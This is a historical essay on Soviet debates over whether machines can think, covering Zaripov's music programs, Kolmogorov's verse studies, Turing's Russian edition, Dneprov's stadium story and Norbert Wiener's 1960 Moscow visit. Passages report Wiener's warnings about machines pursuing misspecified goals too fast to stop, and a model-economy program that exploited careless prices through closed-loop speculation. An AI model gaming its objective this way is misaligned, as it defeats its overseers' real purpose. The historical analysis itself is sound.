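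In his 1963 book *Cybernetics and Music*, Zaripov called the machine an aid to investigating the secrets of creativity. He was not trying to replace composers. *Моделирование транспозиции инвариантных отношений и музыкальных вариаций на вычислительной машине* (Zaripov, 1973) described an algorithm that produces variations on a given theme. Listeners recognise a theme in its variations because something in it has stayed the same. Anyone with a theory of what stays the same can program it and hear whether the variations still sound related. Zaripov therefore presented his modelling as an objective method for music theory.

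### Seventy songs

Kolmogorov thought most discussion of machine composition was naive. In his 1961 lecture, which Berg and colleagues reprinted, he made an exception for Zaripov's work but criticized in detail a cruder design he had seen in American journals and occasionally in Soviet ones.

The machine's memory holds the notes of many songs, say 70. The machine takes the first four notes of one song and searches the others for the same four notes in the same order. It picks one of the matches at random and copies the note that follows. It then searches again using the last four of its five notes, copies another note and continues in this way.

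Kolmogorov asked what would happen if the machine searched for seven notes. Two pieces hardly ever share seven notes in a row, so once the machine had started a song, it would have to continue it to the end. If it searched for only two notes, so many songs would match that it would produce a jumble of sounds.

A rough calculation, which is not Kolmogorov's, shows how quickly one failure turns into the other. Suppose the 70 songs have 50 notes each, or 3,500 in all, and every note is equally likely to be any of the eight in a scale from one C to the next. There are 8ᵏ possible sequences of k notes, so a given sequence should appear by chance about 3,500/8ᵏ times.

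| Notes to match (k) | Possible sequences | Expected chance matches |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | about 55 |
| 4 | 4,096 | about 0.9 |
| 7 | 2,097,152 | about 0.002 |

When the machine matches seven notes, there is about one chance in 600 that any other place in the store fits. It therefore copies the eighth note of the song it began with, searches for notes two to eight, finds only the same song, and keeps copying it. When it matches two notes, it has about 55 places to copy from at every step. Any three notes in a row will come from a real song, but nothing connects them with the phrase before. Matching four notes gives a result between these two. Real tunes share stock phrases, so matches are more common than the table suggests, and the machine can follow one song for a while and then switch to another. The result sounds a little like the stored songs because it consists of pieces of them,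 each at least five notes long.

Some authors had seriously claimed that a machine which matched more notes would write more classical music, and that one which matched fewer would move towards jazz. Kolmogorov quoted this as an example of what passed for research. His deeper objection was that nobody could yet say in objective terms how beings that need music differ from beings that do not, so anyone who went straight to composing would be modelling only external features. He did not explain why this criticism did not apply to Zaripov. Zaripov had at least worked out rules for what makes a melody acceptable, while the other machines only copied, but his rules also describe tunes without explaining why anyone wants them.

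A machine is limited to copying or noise only if it has to match passages exactly. Current systems, as Nautilus describes them, are neural networks that learn the statistics of a vast collection of music by filling in blanks. They can respond to a passage that merely resembles one in the collection, so they can take account of far more than seven notes without having to repeat a song. The composer John Supko still dismisses much of their output as third-rate imitation of Bach, which is a different fault from the copying and noise that Kolmogorov described.

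### Verse as a laboratory

Kolmogorov chose verse for his own research on creative work. A poet has to say something while satisfying a metre, and anyone can check how the words do both. Alexander Shtern, who as a student in 1939 had helped write a comic poem in the stanza of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*, sent Kolmogorov a note after hearing him lecture on the subject at the Polytechnic Museum in Moscow. Shtern objected that the substance of poetry lies in particular words, images and sounds, which statistical analysis cannot capture.

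Kolmogorov replied by letter, calling the study of verse a laboratory for examining the elementary mechanisms of unconscious creative activity. He thought a comic versifier was as useful for this purpose as Pushkin, since both have to fit speech to a fixed pattern. He was pleased to learn that Shtern had composed one stanza during a 45-minute lecture.

Kolmogorov described how a large poem takes shape. The poet starts from a general idea that no formula can express. The first images of the characters appear along with a vague impression of how the verse should sound, and the poet chooses a metre and a stanza. The poet later works out the rhythm of the episodes, the pauses within sentences and the order of words in single lines. Meaning and sound keep influencing each other at every level. If this is right, Shtern's images and words can be studied, because the demands of form helped to produce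 them.

His example was a line from Pushkin, "Ty dlya sebya lish' khochesh' voli" ("You want freedom only for yourself"). An iambic line alternates weak and strong syllables, starting with a weak one. Pushkin could have kept to this pattern with the same six words by writing "Lish' dlya sebya ty khochesh' voli" or "Ty khochesh' dlya sebya lish' voli". Instead, he separated *ty* ("you") from its verb, so the reader has to stress it. The line therefore opens with a strong syllable, which puts the weight of the accusation on "you". Metrical convention allows this, but the effect is powerful and Pushkin used it rarely.

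One line could be an accident, so researchers use statistics. Pushkin's usual line has four strong places. In Russian the last always carries a stress and each of the other three may or may not, which gives 2³ = 8 conceivable patterns. Some of these are more common in ordinary Russian because its words are often long and have only one stress each. Researchers therefore compare how often a poet uses each pattern with how often it would occur in ordinary Russian, and any large difference is evidence of a preference. Kolmogorov mentioned a similar departure in *Onegin*, which has more voiced consonants than the language at large. He thought his group's best results were on Vladimir Mayakovsky, who said that a rhythmic hum ran through each of his poems. The group could define some features of that hum exactly.

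Counts like these can show a poet's preference, even an unconscious one, but not how the poet arrived at it, so they answer only part of Shtern's objection. The mathematician Boris Gnedenko, who wrote an afterword to the letter, gathered from their conversations that Kolmogorov hoped to uncover the secrets of thinking by studying verse. Kolmogorov was not interested in using statistics to identify who wrote disputed texts.

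The same was true of building machines that write poems, and Kolmogorov told Shtern he had hoped that intelligent listeners would see this for themselves. He was more concerned about two tendencies among the young. Some believed that reason could investigate everything, but had such a crude idea of what it would find that they ended in a "rather boring utilitarianism". Poletaev's letter to the newspaper could serve as an example of this. Others looked for proof that the mind could not be reduced to matter, or turned to religion, and resented cybernetics. Kolmogorov illustrated this second tendency with gramophone records. A typical intellectual, he wrote, thinks a good recording is inferior because it is mechanical, and prefers a live performance with people making noise. In antiquity, people would have thought the record a miracle and taken a dead singer's voice on it as evidence of immortality.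 Kolmogorov held that human culture has lasting value and needs no such support. In the 1961 lecture he applied this view to creative work, which does not lose value when we understand it.

### Does a machine only rearrange?

The usual objection to creative machines was that a machine only carries out a human design, recombining what people have put into it and adding nothing. Kol'man applied this argument even to programs that produce scientific hypotheses.

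The objection fully applies to the machine with 70 songs. It applies less well to creative work, because Pushkin's line is also a rearrangement, using the same six words as two duller lines. Pushkin's contribution was to see which order was better. A machine that can judge its combinations is therefore doing at least part of what a poet does, and the objection applies to one that cannot. Zaripov's program judged notes in a small way, by rejecting those that broke a rule, although Zaripov supplied the rules.

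Poletaev answered the part about programming in a popular 1966 article, "Does It Think or Not?", which Fet reprints. He wrote that even an average program tests conditions and chooses its next steps accordingly, whereas people imagine something like a gramophone record, with every action fixed in order. If the program also makes random choices, two runs can go quite differently. He compared the programmer to a teacher, who cannot foresee everything a pupil will do.

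He had seen an example himself. Some colleagues had written a program to manage a simplified model of a national economy, with various industries, consumption and foreign trade. It had to accumulate as much as possible of certain products by a set date. When they ran it, the program cut back industry and put all its funds into speculation on the foreign market, a strategy nobody had programmed or thought of beforehand. The programmers had chosen the prices there carelessly, so the program could buy and sell in a closed circle and make a profit each time.

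This shows that a program can do something its author did not have in mind. It is less useful for deciding whether a program can be creative, because people set the goal and then had to judge whether the program's unexpected way of reaching it was brilliant or silly. A defender of Kol'man could argue that the standard of success still came from outside the program.

In his letter, Kolmogorov suggested how people acquire such standards. In his example, young men tie their ties, wear their jackets open, bow and smile in many different ways. Others imitate some of these manners and ignore the rest, until a recognisable idea of elegance emerges that no one person designed. He suspected that new methods in art arise through similar processes, and thought them as hard to predict as the change of taste that led from Pushkin to Mayakovsky. An automaton that set fashions was only a thought experiment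 for him. But if he was right, an individual poet also gets much of his standard from outside, and anyone raising the objection would have to explain why this disqualifies only machines.

By the mid-1960s many people held much the same position as Kol'man, that a machine can model thinking without thinking. Poletaev accepted this for the machines of his day but did not believe it settled anything. Some models, such as a machine's model of addition, do the work of the original. His example was a computer that models the dispatcher of a steel mill and issues orders that the mill can carry out just as it would a person's. Similarly, a program that models a composer produces a tune that people can sing, but they cannot tell from the tune whether anything in the machine corresponds to wanting to write one.

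Poletaev wrote in a 1971 preface to a collection of translated articles on robots that the first programmers to work on music, verse and chess had picked the easiest problems to show that something was possible, and that progress had then slowed. Machines still could not reliably tell a chair from a table, which a dog or a lizard does easily. The debate about thinking had stalled as well. Cyberneticists had said they would quickly program thinking if somebody defined it. Their opponents defined it as the highest form of the reflection of reality, but as far as Poletaev knew, nobody had managed to write a program from that definition.

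## Turing's question in Russian, 1960–1961

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing had already tried to do without a definition of thinking. He began with the question "Can machines think?" but replaced it with a game. If the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the word "think", he wrote, an opinion poll could settle it, which he considered absurd.

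In Turing's imitation game, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, without seeing or hearing them, and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the questioner, for instance by lying about the length of his hair, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the questioner would be wrong as often as before. The questioner can choose any subject, so a machine that knows only chess would soon be found out, but a machine can also give itself away by calculating too quickly and accurately. In one of Turing's examples, the player takes half a minute to add 34,957 to 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low.

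Turing expected people to object that a machine could win the imitation game without feeling or understanding anything. He replied that, on this view, the only way to be sure that a machine or another person thinks is to be that machine or person. Instead, people follow what he called the "polite convention that everyone thinks".

In the Soviet Union this became the black-box argument. Engineers call a device a black box when they know what goes in and what comes out but not what happens inside. The CIA (1964) summarised the version that some speakers defended at a Moscow conference in 1962 in a report on Soviet research into artificial intelligence. They argued that we are each aware of our own consciousness and credit other people with it because they respond to things as we do. If a machine gives the same responses, we have the same grounds for thinking it conscious. The grounds are not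 quite the same, though, because other people also have brains like ours and grew up much as we did.

Tondl (1963), reviewing the Soviet discussion for Czech readers in *K diskusi o perspektivách kybernetiky*, raised a different objection, that someone can be convinced a machine thinks when it does not. This is a fair objection to the game as a proof, but Turing had offered it as a replacement for the question. Tondl credited him with the practical value of this replacement, since it sets people the task of finding algorithms for whatever we call thinking.

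### A small book with a new title

Turing's paper came out in Russian in 1960 as a small book, *Can a Machine Think?* Yu. Danilov translated it, and the logician Sofya Yanovskaya (1896–1966) edited it and wrote the preface. *Sofia A. Yanovskaya* (Kilakos 2019) lists the book among her translations, but *Sof'ya Aleksandrovna Yanovskaya* (Bashmakova, Demidov and Uspenskii 1996) describes her as its editor.

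Yanovskaya was well placed to publish a foreign book on a delicate subject. She had joined the Bolsheviks in 1918 and served as a political commissar in the civil war. In 1931 she and Kol'man wrote that the crisis of capitalism was depriving mathematics of its materialist methods. She later worked mainly on mathematical logic, which some Marxist philosophers distrusted, and in 1959 became the first head of Moscow University's department in the subject. Tatiana Levina describes this as a reversal of strategy, from attacking "bourgeois" assumptions to defending the field.

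She also organised translations of Western logicians and wrote long introductions to them. In her preface to a textbook by the Polish logician Alfred Tarski, she called him a blatant example of philosophical conservatism, but the book was made available to Soviet students. Her preface to Turing was less critical. According to Bashmakova and colleagues, it contained an original analysis of the potential capabilities of people and machines.

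The book had an appendix, "The General and Logical Theory of Automata" by the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann. Von Neumann compared computers with the nervous system and asked whether an automaton could build another one as complicated as itself. He suspected that automata below a certain level of complexity can produce only simpler automata, while those above it can copy themselves or build something more complex, though he could not say exactly where that level lay. Soviet readers who had learnt from Engels that quantity turns into quality now had a mathematician's suggestion of how this might happen in machines.

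James Newman's American anthology *The World of Mathematics* had printed the two papers next to each other in 1956, with Turing's under the heading "Can a Machine Think?", and the Russian edition probably took both the pairing and the title from there. Tondl remarks that reprints usually carried a title of this sort. It was still an odd question to put on the cover, since Turing considered it "too meaningless" to deserve discussion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* (2003) points out. A 2018 Russian edition, in a new translation by K. Korolev, is titled *Computing Machines and Reason*, which is much closer to Turing's own title.

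The change mattered because Soviet philosophers could already answer the question on the cover by consulting Engels and Lenin on whether thought belongs only to the highest forms of matter. But people would have to play Turing's game to find out how often a questioner would mistake a machine for a woman. A philosopher could even concede that a machine might win every game and still deny that it thinks, and one took almost exactly this position in the year the book appeared.

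### The charge of geocentrism

In 1959 M. N. Andryushchenko published an article on cybernetics in the journal *Filosofskie nauki* (Philosophical Sciences). She held that machines work by the laws of inorganic nature and that thought is a product of highly organised living matter, so the question of whether machines can think was not open to debate. Borshchev, Rokhlin and Il'in, who also published on the subject at the Kazan Aviation Institute, replied to her the next year. In *Some Philosophical Problems of Cybernetics* (1961), they wanted to show that dialectical materialism leaves the question open. An American government agency issued both sides of the exchange in English in March 1961.

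They began with two accusations that Soviet critics had made against Wiener and the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby. One was idealism. They replied that an idealist believes consciousness comes before matter, but a machine is a material object, so it is not idealism to say that it might think.

The other accusation was mechanicism. Their example was an American, James Culbertson, who thought that a robot with enough components could behave exactly like a man. They agreed that consciousness is not reducible to the processes in the brain. But they argued that life is not reducible to chemistry either, and it arose from lifeless matter as that matter became more complex. A chemist who tries to make a simple living thing is therefore not denying that life is something new. They asked why an engineer who makes automata more complex should be taken to deny that thought is something new.

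They recognised the obvious objection that life came from lifeless matter, whereas consciousness came from life. They replied that in practice this assumes life is the only possible basis for consciousness. They called this assumption "geocentricity", about which Engels had been very unflattering. They argued that there could be two classes of conscious system, one based on life and the other on some other form of motion, and that in the space age people should be prepared to meet the second.

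Engels supports them less than they suggest. In *Dialectics of Nature* he called the geocentric standpoint in astronomy a prejudice, but he added that for us only a geocentric physics, chemistry and biology is possible. The charge is a good one even without his authority. We know of one planet where minds have developed, and we can't infer from the fact that all of them belong to animals what is possible elsewhere, or that we should expect minds in machines.

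Andryushchenko had also written that a machine has no aims, needs or criteria. Borshchev and colleagues adopted the Soviet philosopher V. P. Tugarinov's definition, that a person has an aim if he pictures the result of an action before he acts, and sketched a machine that would meet it. The machine would have artificial sense organs and a store of human knowledge written in a formal language. A general algorithm supplied by people would use both to draw up several possible sets of commands and compare them by some criterion, such as whether the machine would preserve its own structure. Choosing the best set would count as setting a goal, and carrying it out as pursuing that goal. They answered the complaint that only people apply knowledge from old problems to new ones by saying that a machine could keep that knowledge in its memory too.

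### Andryushchenko's reply

Andryushchenko noticed that her opponents sometimes attributed thinking to machines and sometimes "a quality analogous" to it. She did not object to the second claim, but she called the first a vulgar form of materialism. Her example was a toy that "learns" to go round an obstacle. An animal avoids the obstacle because hitting it hurts, she argued, while the toy avoids it because of its designer, who could equally well have made it keep hitting the obstacle.

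She thought needs came from metabolism. A living body must keep exchanging matter with its surroundings or fall apart, so it has something at stake in what it does. A computer does not. One can see computers standing switched off at an industrial exhibition, she wrote, and isolation is the best way to keep them safe. She made the same point about some imaginary machines in a popular book by L. Teplov, which crawl into the sun to charge their batteries and into the shade when the batteries are full. They look as if they want something, but anyone can shut one away and find it in working order later. (The American translator calls these machines "eurygasters", after a genus of bug. The Russian was probably *cherepashki*, which can mean either that bug or little tortoises, like the light-seeking robots of the British physiologist Grey Walter.)

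She replied to the argument about quantity and quality that not every increase in quantity produces a radically new quality, and that adding valves only gives you more valves. She looked instead to organic synthesis as the route to an artificial mind, and expected great victories there.

Her last argument was that bees build hexagonal cells, which give the most room for the least wax, while mathematicians, by her account, arrived at the same answer only in the nineteenth century. Nobody concludes from this that bees are cleverer than mathematicians. The same result can have different causes, so a machine that gets a thinker's results may not be thinking. This is also a good objection to the black-box argument if the only evidence is a single performance. It is weaker against Turing's test, because the questioner can change the subject and expose a machine that can do only one task, as a bee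 can build only one kind of structure.

She supported the point with Marx's remark that the worst architect differs from the best bee because he builds the cell in his head before he builds it in wax. But the machine that Borshchev and colleagues had described constructs several plans and compares them before it acts, so by Marx's test it belongs with the architects. Her argument from needs is stronger. The imagined machine tries to preserve itself because a programmer has given it that criterion, and nothing in its construction makes self-preservation matter to it. One could answer that animals did not choose their needs either, and that natural selection left them with bodies that act to survive. Needs would then depend on how a system works, regardless of its origin, and a machine that broke down unless it kept itself supplied might have them too.

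### Three objections

The Kazan authors returned to the subject in 1961 with their own paper, "Can a Machine Think?", in the institute's *Works*. The CIA, which knew the paper from an abstract, called the institute a somewhat surprising source for philosophy. The paper dealt with three objections: that no algorithm can solve certain problems, that thinking is more than a physical operation, and that nobody can model a person's inner world.

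The first objection rests on a theorem that no program can correctly determine, from the text of any given program, whether that program will ever stop when it receives its own text. If such a program, H, existed, a programmer could write another program, D, that passes whatever text it receives to H. D would then run for ever if H's output was "it stops", and stop if H's output was "it never stops". When D receives its own text, either output from H is wrong, so H cannot exist. Kol'man had used theorems of this kind in 1955 to argue that no machine could entirely replace a mathematician.

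The authors found this unconvincing, mainly because, as Tondl wrote, people cannot solve such problems either. Tondl added that people and machines can both try methods that do not guarantee an answer, such as successive approximation or trial and error. Turing had made a similar reply in the paper that Yanovskaya edited, arguing that nobody had shown the human intellect to be free of such limits, and that people give wrong answers too often to be pleased when a machine does. Tondl also wrote that comparing limited machines with unlimited people is as unscientific as geocentrism was in its day. The Kazan authors' first article had used "geocentrism" more narrowly, to mean the belief that mind needs living matter.

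They had answered the second objection in 1960 with the comparison to life. If thinking is more than the physical operations it depends on, this is as true of the brain as of a machine, and the brain still thinks, so the objection does not distinguish between them.

They had least to offer on whether a machine could have an inner world. According to the CIA's summary, they reject all three objections together, arguing that cybernetics gives people the first real means of finding out what consciousness and cognition consist of. They predict that people will be able to make conscious systems of a new type. This is a plan for research, and even a complete list of the elements of consciousness would help persuade someone who doubts that a machine has any experience only if the doubter agreed that the list left nothing out. The other available reply was the black-box argument, which Anatoly Dneprov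 set out to refute the same year in "The Game", his story about mathematicians in a stadium.

### Dneprov's stadium

Dneprov was the pen name of Anatoly Mitskevich, a physicist who had spent thirteen years in Soviet military intelligence. He published the story in the popular science magazine *Znanie – sila* (Knowledge Is Power) in 1961, but it was later forgotten. *A Russian Chinese Room story antedating Searle's 1980 discussion* (hardproblem.ru, 2018) prints it in English. According to that article, the philosopher A. L. Dobrokhotov remembered the plot in an interview but not the author, and a reader named Egor Smirnov recognised the story from his description.

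Professor Zarubin, who organises the game, calls it "purely mathematical". He seats the 1,400 delegates to a mathematical congress in blocks on the grass of Moscow's Lenin Stadium and explains the rules three times. The narrator has to pass on only the first four digits of each binary number he receives, so when he hears 111010 he tells the girl in front of him 1110. By the third hour he has handled at least seventy numbers. It is hot, and the girl, a student from Saratov, decides her Sunday is ruined and slips out. The narrator gives his next number to somebody else.

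The next day the delegates meet to discuss whether machines can think. While they wait, the narrator argues with his roommate Anton Golovin, "the cybernetics nut". Golovin says that he cannot know whether the narrator has any thoughts, and that people have only agreed out of politeness that they all think. He argues that the only objective evidence is how someone handles logical and mathematical problems, and that a machine can handle those. This is the black-box argument, in words very close to Turing's. The narrator objects that somebody has to program the machine. Golovin asks whether the narrator himself lives without a program. The narrator says that he composed his own, but Golovin doubts it and adds that a large machine can do that too.

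Zarubin then asks who knows Portuguese. Nobody does, and he reveals that the day before, the delegates translated a Portuguese sentence by acting as the parts of a Ural, the make of computer on which Zaripov had composed his melodies. The Georgians were the memory, the Ukrainians held the rules of grammar and the Russians held the dictionary. The sentence means that the greatest goals are achieved through small but continuous effort, but the last word came out as gibberish because someone had left early.

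Zarubin argues that translating the sentence required no thought, because the young mathematicians who played the game produced a correct translation without knowing what they were doing. He concludes, to a roar of agreement from the hall, that an electronic computer does not think either, because it does the same work with valves and magnets, which are even less capable of thought than the players.

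Golovin objects that the players were acting as single neurons, and nobody has ever claimed that each neuron has its own thoughts. He says a thought is the joint product of a great many neurons. Zarubin answers that in that case the air over the stadium must have been full of machine "superthoughts" that the players knew nothing about, something like Hegel's world reason, and Golovin stops short and sits down.

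He gave up too early. Zarubin's reply makes the idea sound ridiculous but contains no argument against it. A whole often has properties that its parts lack. No single molecule of water is wet, and no player in the stadium could translate Portuguese, though the players together did. The mistake also belonged to the whole, since the girl who left had no idea that she was spoiling a word. Zarubin's reasoning would apply to nerve cells too, and he escapes this only by calling thought a higher form of motion of living matter, which is Andryushchenko's position and what Zarubin was supposed to prove.

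His appeal to Turing is no better. He tells the delegates that, according to Turing, we must become a machine to find out whether machines think, and that this is what they did on Sunday. Turing mentioned the idea only to show where his opponents' view led. In any case, the players had become only parts of a machine, so what they noticed can't show whether the whole machine was thinking, any more than examining one neuron would show whether a brain is.

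This does not mean that the stadium understood Portuguese, since it only translated one sentence with a dictionary and some rules of grammar. It would have lost the imitation game at the first follow-up question, because it could not have said whether the sentence was true or given an example of someone it described. The story's argument is therefore fairly convincing about the translation programs of 1961, but it does not apply to a machine that can hold a conversation.

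In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle published a thought experiment that Kirtchik considers very similar to Dneprov's. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he looks up the characters by their shape and passes out other characters as the book directs. Searle supposed that the answers were as good as a native speaker's. The man still does not understand any Chinese, and Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

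Searle's version is stronger than Dneprov's in two ways. His room gives the answers of a fluent speaker, so it would pass Turing's test. He also had a reply to people who argued, as Golovin had, that the whole system understands even if the man does not. Searle said the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be in the man, and he would still know no Chinese. Dneprov could not have given this reply, because his rules were spread over 1,400 people. The reply isn't decisive, since a man who had memorised such a book would say in English that he knew no Chinese and insist in Chinese that he spoke it well. One can take this as a sign that two systems are running in one head, and that his English answer is evidence only about the English-speaking one.

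Kolmogorov, who proposed his own criterion of thinking in the spring of 1961, found Turing's wording simple but incomplete. The imitation game only requires players to answer questions, and it does not cover Kolmogorov's own questions about reproduction, evolution and desire.

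## Norbert Wiener in Moscow, 1960

Norbert Wiener came to Moscow in June 1960, the year Turing's paper appeared in Russian. Ten years earlier the Soviet press had called him a charlatan, but now his lecture drew more people than the hall could hold. Turing had asked how to tell whether a machine thinks. Wiener worried more that people would hand decisions to machines that worked too fast to follow and pursued the wrong goal because someone had described the intended one badly. He had published these warnings in the American journal *Science* less than eight weeks before the lecture.

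### The warning in *Science*

Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) began with a belief he attributed to the man in the street, that a machine can give back only what people have put into it. People took this to mean that a machine's makers would always control it and could change its course whenever they liked, so they dismissed the Victorian writer Samuel Butler, who had predicted that machines might come to control mankind. In the Soviet Union, both "Materialist" and Lyapunov had relied on the same belief about what a machine can give back, which Wiener thought people should reject entirely.

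His evidence was an IBM program that played checkers, or draughts. A program of the simplest kind gives each feature of a position a numerical weight. One feature might be the number of pieces the player has gained, and another the number of moves open to the player next turn. With these two features, the program would choose the move with the highest value of

score = w₁ × (pieces gained) + w₂ × (moves available).

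Suppose the weights are 10 and 1. The program can take a piece and leave itself 4 possible moves, or take nothing and leave itself 9. The scores are 14 and 9, so it takes the piece, and an opponent can use the same bait in every game. A learning program stops between games, goes through the record and works out which weights best fit the games that ended in a win. If it raises the second weight to 3, the scores become 22 and 27, and it now leaves the piece alone. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

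Wiener wrote that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such a machine was markedly better than the person who had programmed it. It was still clumsy in the endgame, where it kept using weights suited to a crowded board. He concluded that the machine had escaped its maker's completely effective control. His argument required only that the programmer no longer knew in advance which move the machine would prefer, or quite why. His wording is strong, because the programmer had chosen the features and written the rule for changing the weights, and could unplug the machine at any time.

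Wiener granted that people may in principle eventually understand any machine they build, but he worried that they might understand it too late. A machine can finish its task long before anyone has worked out how it was doing it, and by then criticism cannot prevent anything. He compared the people in charge to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot feel his body's position. Similarly, an off switch helps only if somebody knows when to press it. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy sets a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master returns. Wiener added that if the boy had had to look up the counter-spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it.

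A machine's speed would matter less if the machine were doing what its owners wanted. Wiener retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" to show how a machine could do exactly what they asked for instead. In the story, a man acquires a talisman that grants wishes and asks for £200. Soon afterwards, an official from his son's factory arrives to say that the machinery has killed the son and the company is sending £200 as consolation. Wiener wrote that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

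Wiener's gravest example was a learning machine that decides when to press the button in a nuclear war. It could not learn from real wars, because fighting enough of them would probably leave nobody alive, so its makers would have to train it on war games. If the rules for winning left out something that mattered to the country, the machine might find a policy that won the game but destroyed the country.

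The machines in these examples would be dangerous even if they were not conscious, hostile or cleverer than people. Wiener also made a less convincing argument about intelligence. He wrote that a master wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient but cannot fully have both, and that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman owners. But slaves had wishes of their own before anyone gave them orders, and Wiener did not explain where a machine would get wishes.

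Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and produces only what people have put into it, unless it malfunctions. Any intentions it seems to have, he wrote, are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. Lyapunov had said nearly the same thing in 1954. Samuel's argument is also compatible with most of Wiener's warning, since a programmer can write every rule and still fail to foresee the results, as Poletaev's colleagues did when speculation emerged in their model economy.

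### The congress and the lecture

Wiener came to Moscow for the first congress of the International Federation of Automatic Control, which opened at Moscow University on 27 June. Edward Feigenbaum, a rather irritated American delegate, described it in *Soviet Cybernetics and Computer Sciences, 1960*. Speakers presented nearly 300 papers in five days, with interpreters translating sentence by sentence. At the opening session, a Soviet deputy premier talked about the problems that automation would bring to "certain societies" that were badly equipped for it, such as unemployment and the need to retrain and move workers.

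Wiener had himself warned that automation could devalue human labour, so the deputy premier was repeating part of his message but applying it only to capitalist countries. The warnings in *Science* are harder to limit to capitalism. In one of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity, and its owner goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner had months to notice the problem, so this is not Wiener's best example of the danger of speed. But it is a good example of a badly chosen purpose, and a state factory with the same program would fill its warehouses just as quickly.

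On 28 June Wiener lectured at the Polytechnic Museum in central Moscow on brain waves and his research on recording them. According to Feigenbaum, between 500 and 700 people came, some had to stand, and many others could not get in. Most of the questions afterwards were about how brains compare with machines. In answer to one, Wiener said he believed that human creativity would always find a higher level than a machine's. This got the loudest applause of the evening, and Feigenbaum thought the Russians were clearly gratified.

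In *Science* Wiener had been more guarded. He described levels of machines, in which the lowest plays by a fixed policy and the next improves its policy by learning. He saw no definite limit to how far up machines could go. He wrote that "for a long time at least" there would be some level at which the brain was better, although that level might keep moving upwards. The answer in Moscow uses the same idea of levels, but has "always" in place of "for a long time at least". Wiener may have been more optimistic in front of an audience, or the qualification may have been lost in the interpreting or in Feigenbaum's notes.

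Even the stronger form of the answer does not address Wiener's warning. He had written in the same article that machines can outdo people at a task by being faster and more precise, without being more intelligent, and that this was enough to make them hard to supervise. An audience could accept that people will always be more creative and still have reason to worry about the missile machine. Feigenbaum does not mention anyone asking about danger.

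Wiener also met the editors of *Voprosy filosofii*. Gerovitch's *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* (2002) reproduces a photograph of Wiener in Moscow with Lyapunov and the biophysicist Gleb Frank. Lyapunov had done most to establish cybernetics in the USSR, and Feigenbaum called him "the Norbert Wiener of Russian cybernetics".

Half a century later, Peters suggested that Soviet scientists could welcome Wiener as a prophet finally returning home. The comparison is apt because Wiener's father had emigrated from Białystok, then in the Russian Empire, but it is a historian's image, not a report from 1960. Feigenbaum's account supports the claim that they were enthusiastic. It also shows how little the authorities wanted Soviet and foreign delegates to talk in private. They put the foreigners in one large hotel and the Soviet delegates in several others, which they would not name. Some foreigners had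 written invitations from Lebedev to visit his computer institute, but the staff refused to let them in and turned one persistent Englishman away by force.

### What Soviet researchers expected

Feigenbaum asked a few Soviet scientists how far they thought machines would go. The most confident was L. I. Gutenmakher, who headed a laboratory for electrical modelling and had just published a popular book on information machines. He believed that a machine would imitate the mental activities of the brain. When Feigenbaum suggested that this might take 50 years, or 20, Gutenmakher said that was too long. He also thought the Americans Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had been too cautious when they predicted, three years earlier, that within a decade a computer would be chess champion and would discover and prove an interesting new theorem.

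Gutenmakher was wrong about chess, since no computer beat a reigning world champion in a match until IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997. Wiener was more careful, reporting in *Science* that friends of his expected master-level chess in 10 to 25 years but declining to make a prediction himself because he was no chess expert. Gutenmakher's forecast seems to have rested more on faith in the machines than on results. His laboratory had some people working on a machine to prove geometry theorems, but it had no game-playing programs and employed no psychologists or physiologists.

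The physiologist A. V. Napalkov made more modest claims and had more results to support them. He and S. N. Braines had built a machine that learned conditioned reflexes, and they took the data for such models from animal experiments. In one experiment, rats and dogs learned two chains of actions that shared a step, one leading to food and the other to water. The researchers then deprived an animal of food, started it on the water chain and watched whether it would switch to the food chain at the shared step. A model of the animal would have to behave in the same way. Napalkov said that many physiologists opposed this approach, and that he had to write popular articles and official memos to persuade people in authority to support it.

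Staff at the computing centre in Tbilisi asked Feigenbaum what practical use a chess-playing machine had. He said that it had no immediate use and that its makers wanted to study how people and computers solve problems. "But who allows you to do this?" they asked. Their own computer was a slow Ural that printed its results on a narrow strip of paper, like an adding machine, and they did not believe him when he told them how much memory some American commercial computers had. People with such equipment had more reason to worry about getting a better machine than about being unable to stop one. This may help explain why Wiener's warnings about speed were discussed so little, although his Moscow audience probably included people with better equipment.

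### Wiener in Soviet editions

Soviet publishers also had to decide what to do with Wiener's pessimism about society, which predated the *Science* article. Peters (2008), in *Betrothal and Betrayal*, quotes the end of the introduction to *Cybernetics*, where Wiener wrote that the new field might help people understand society better but would also help to concentrate power, which he thought was always in the hands of the most unscrupulous. He saw only "a very slight hope" that the good would outweigh the harm. Later in the book he denied that society naturally tends towards balance, citing economic booms and failures, dictatorships and revolutions, and wars that everyone loses. He also compared the state to a wolf pack and thought it stupider than most of its members.

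A Marxist editor could read Wiener's description of booms and failures as a fair account of capitalism. His remarks about power and the state were more awkward because, as Peters argues, his criticism of large, top-heavy institutions applied to the Soviet Union as well as the United States. That is presumably why the 1958 Russian edition was published with cuts.

Peters describes the Soviet reception of Wiener as a kind of Faustian bargain, partly cooperation and partly co-optation, which Wiener entered "unwittingly". Wiener regretted that military institutions had taken up his work, and Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov all held posts connected with the military. Still, the word "bargain" is a little misleading for 1955, when the three Soviet scientists wrote about Wiener's published book and did not need his consent.

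By 1961 Wiener's work was also appearing in other languages of the Soviet Union. The publisher's note in the 1961 Tallinn edition of *Cybernetics*, *Küberneetika ehk juhtimine ja side loomas ning masinas*, describes a brochure about the field's original aims and the research that led Wiener and his colleagues to it, and does not mention power or the state.

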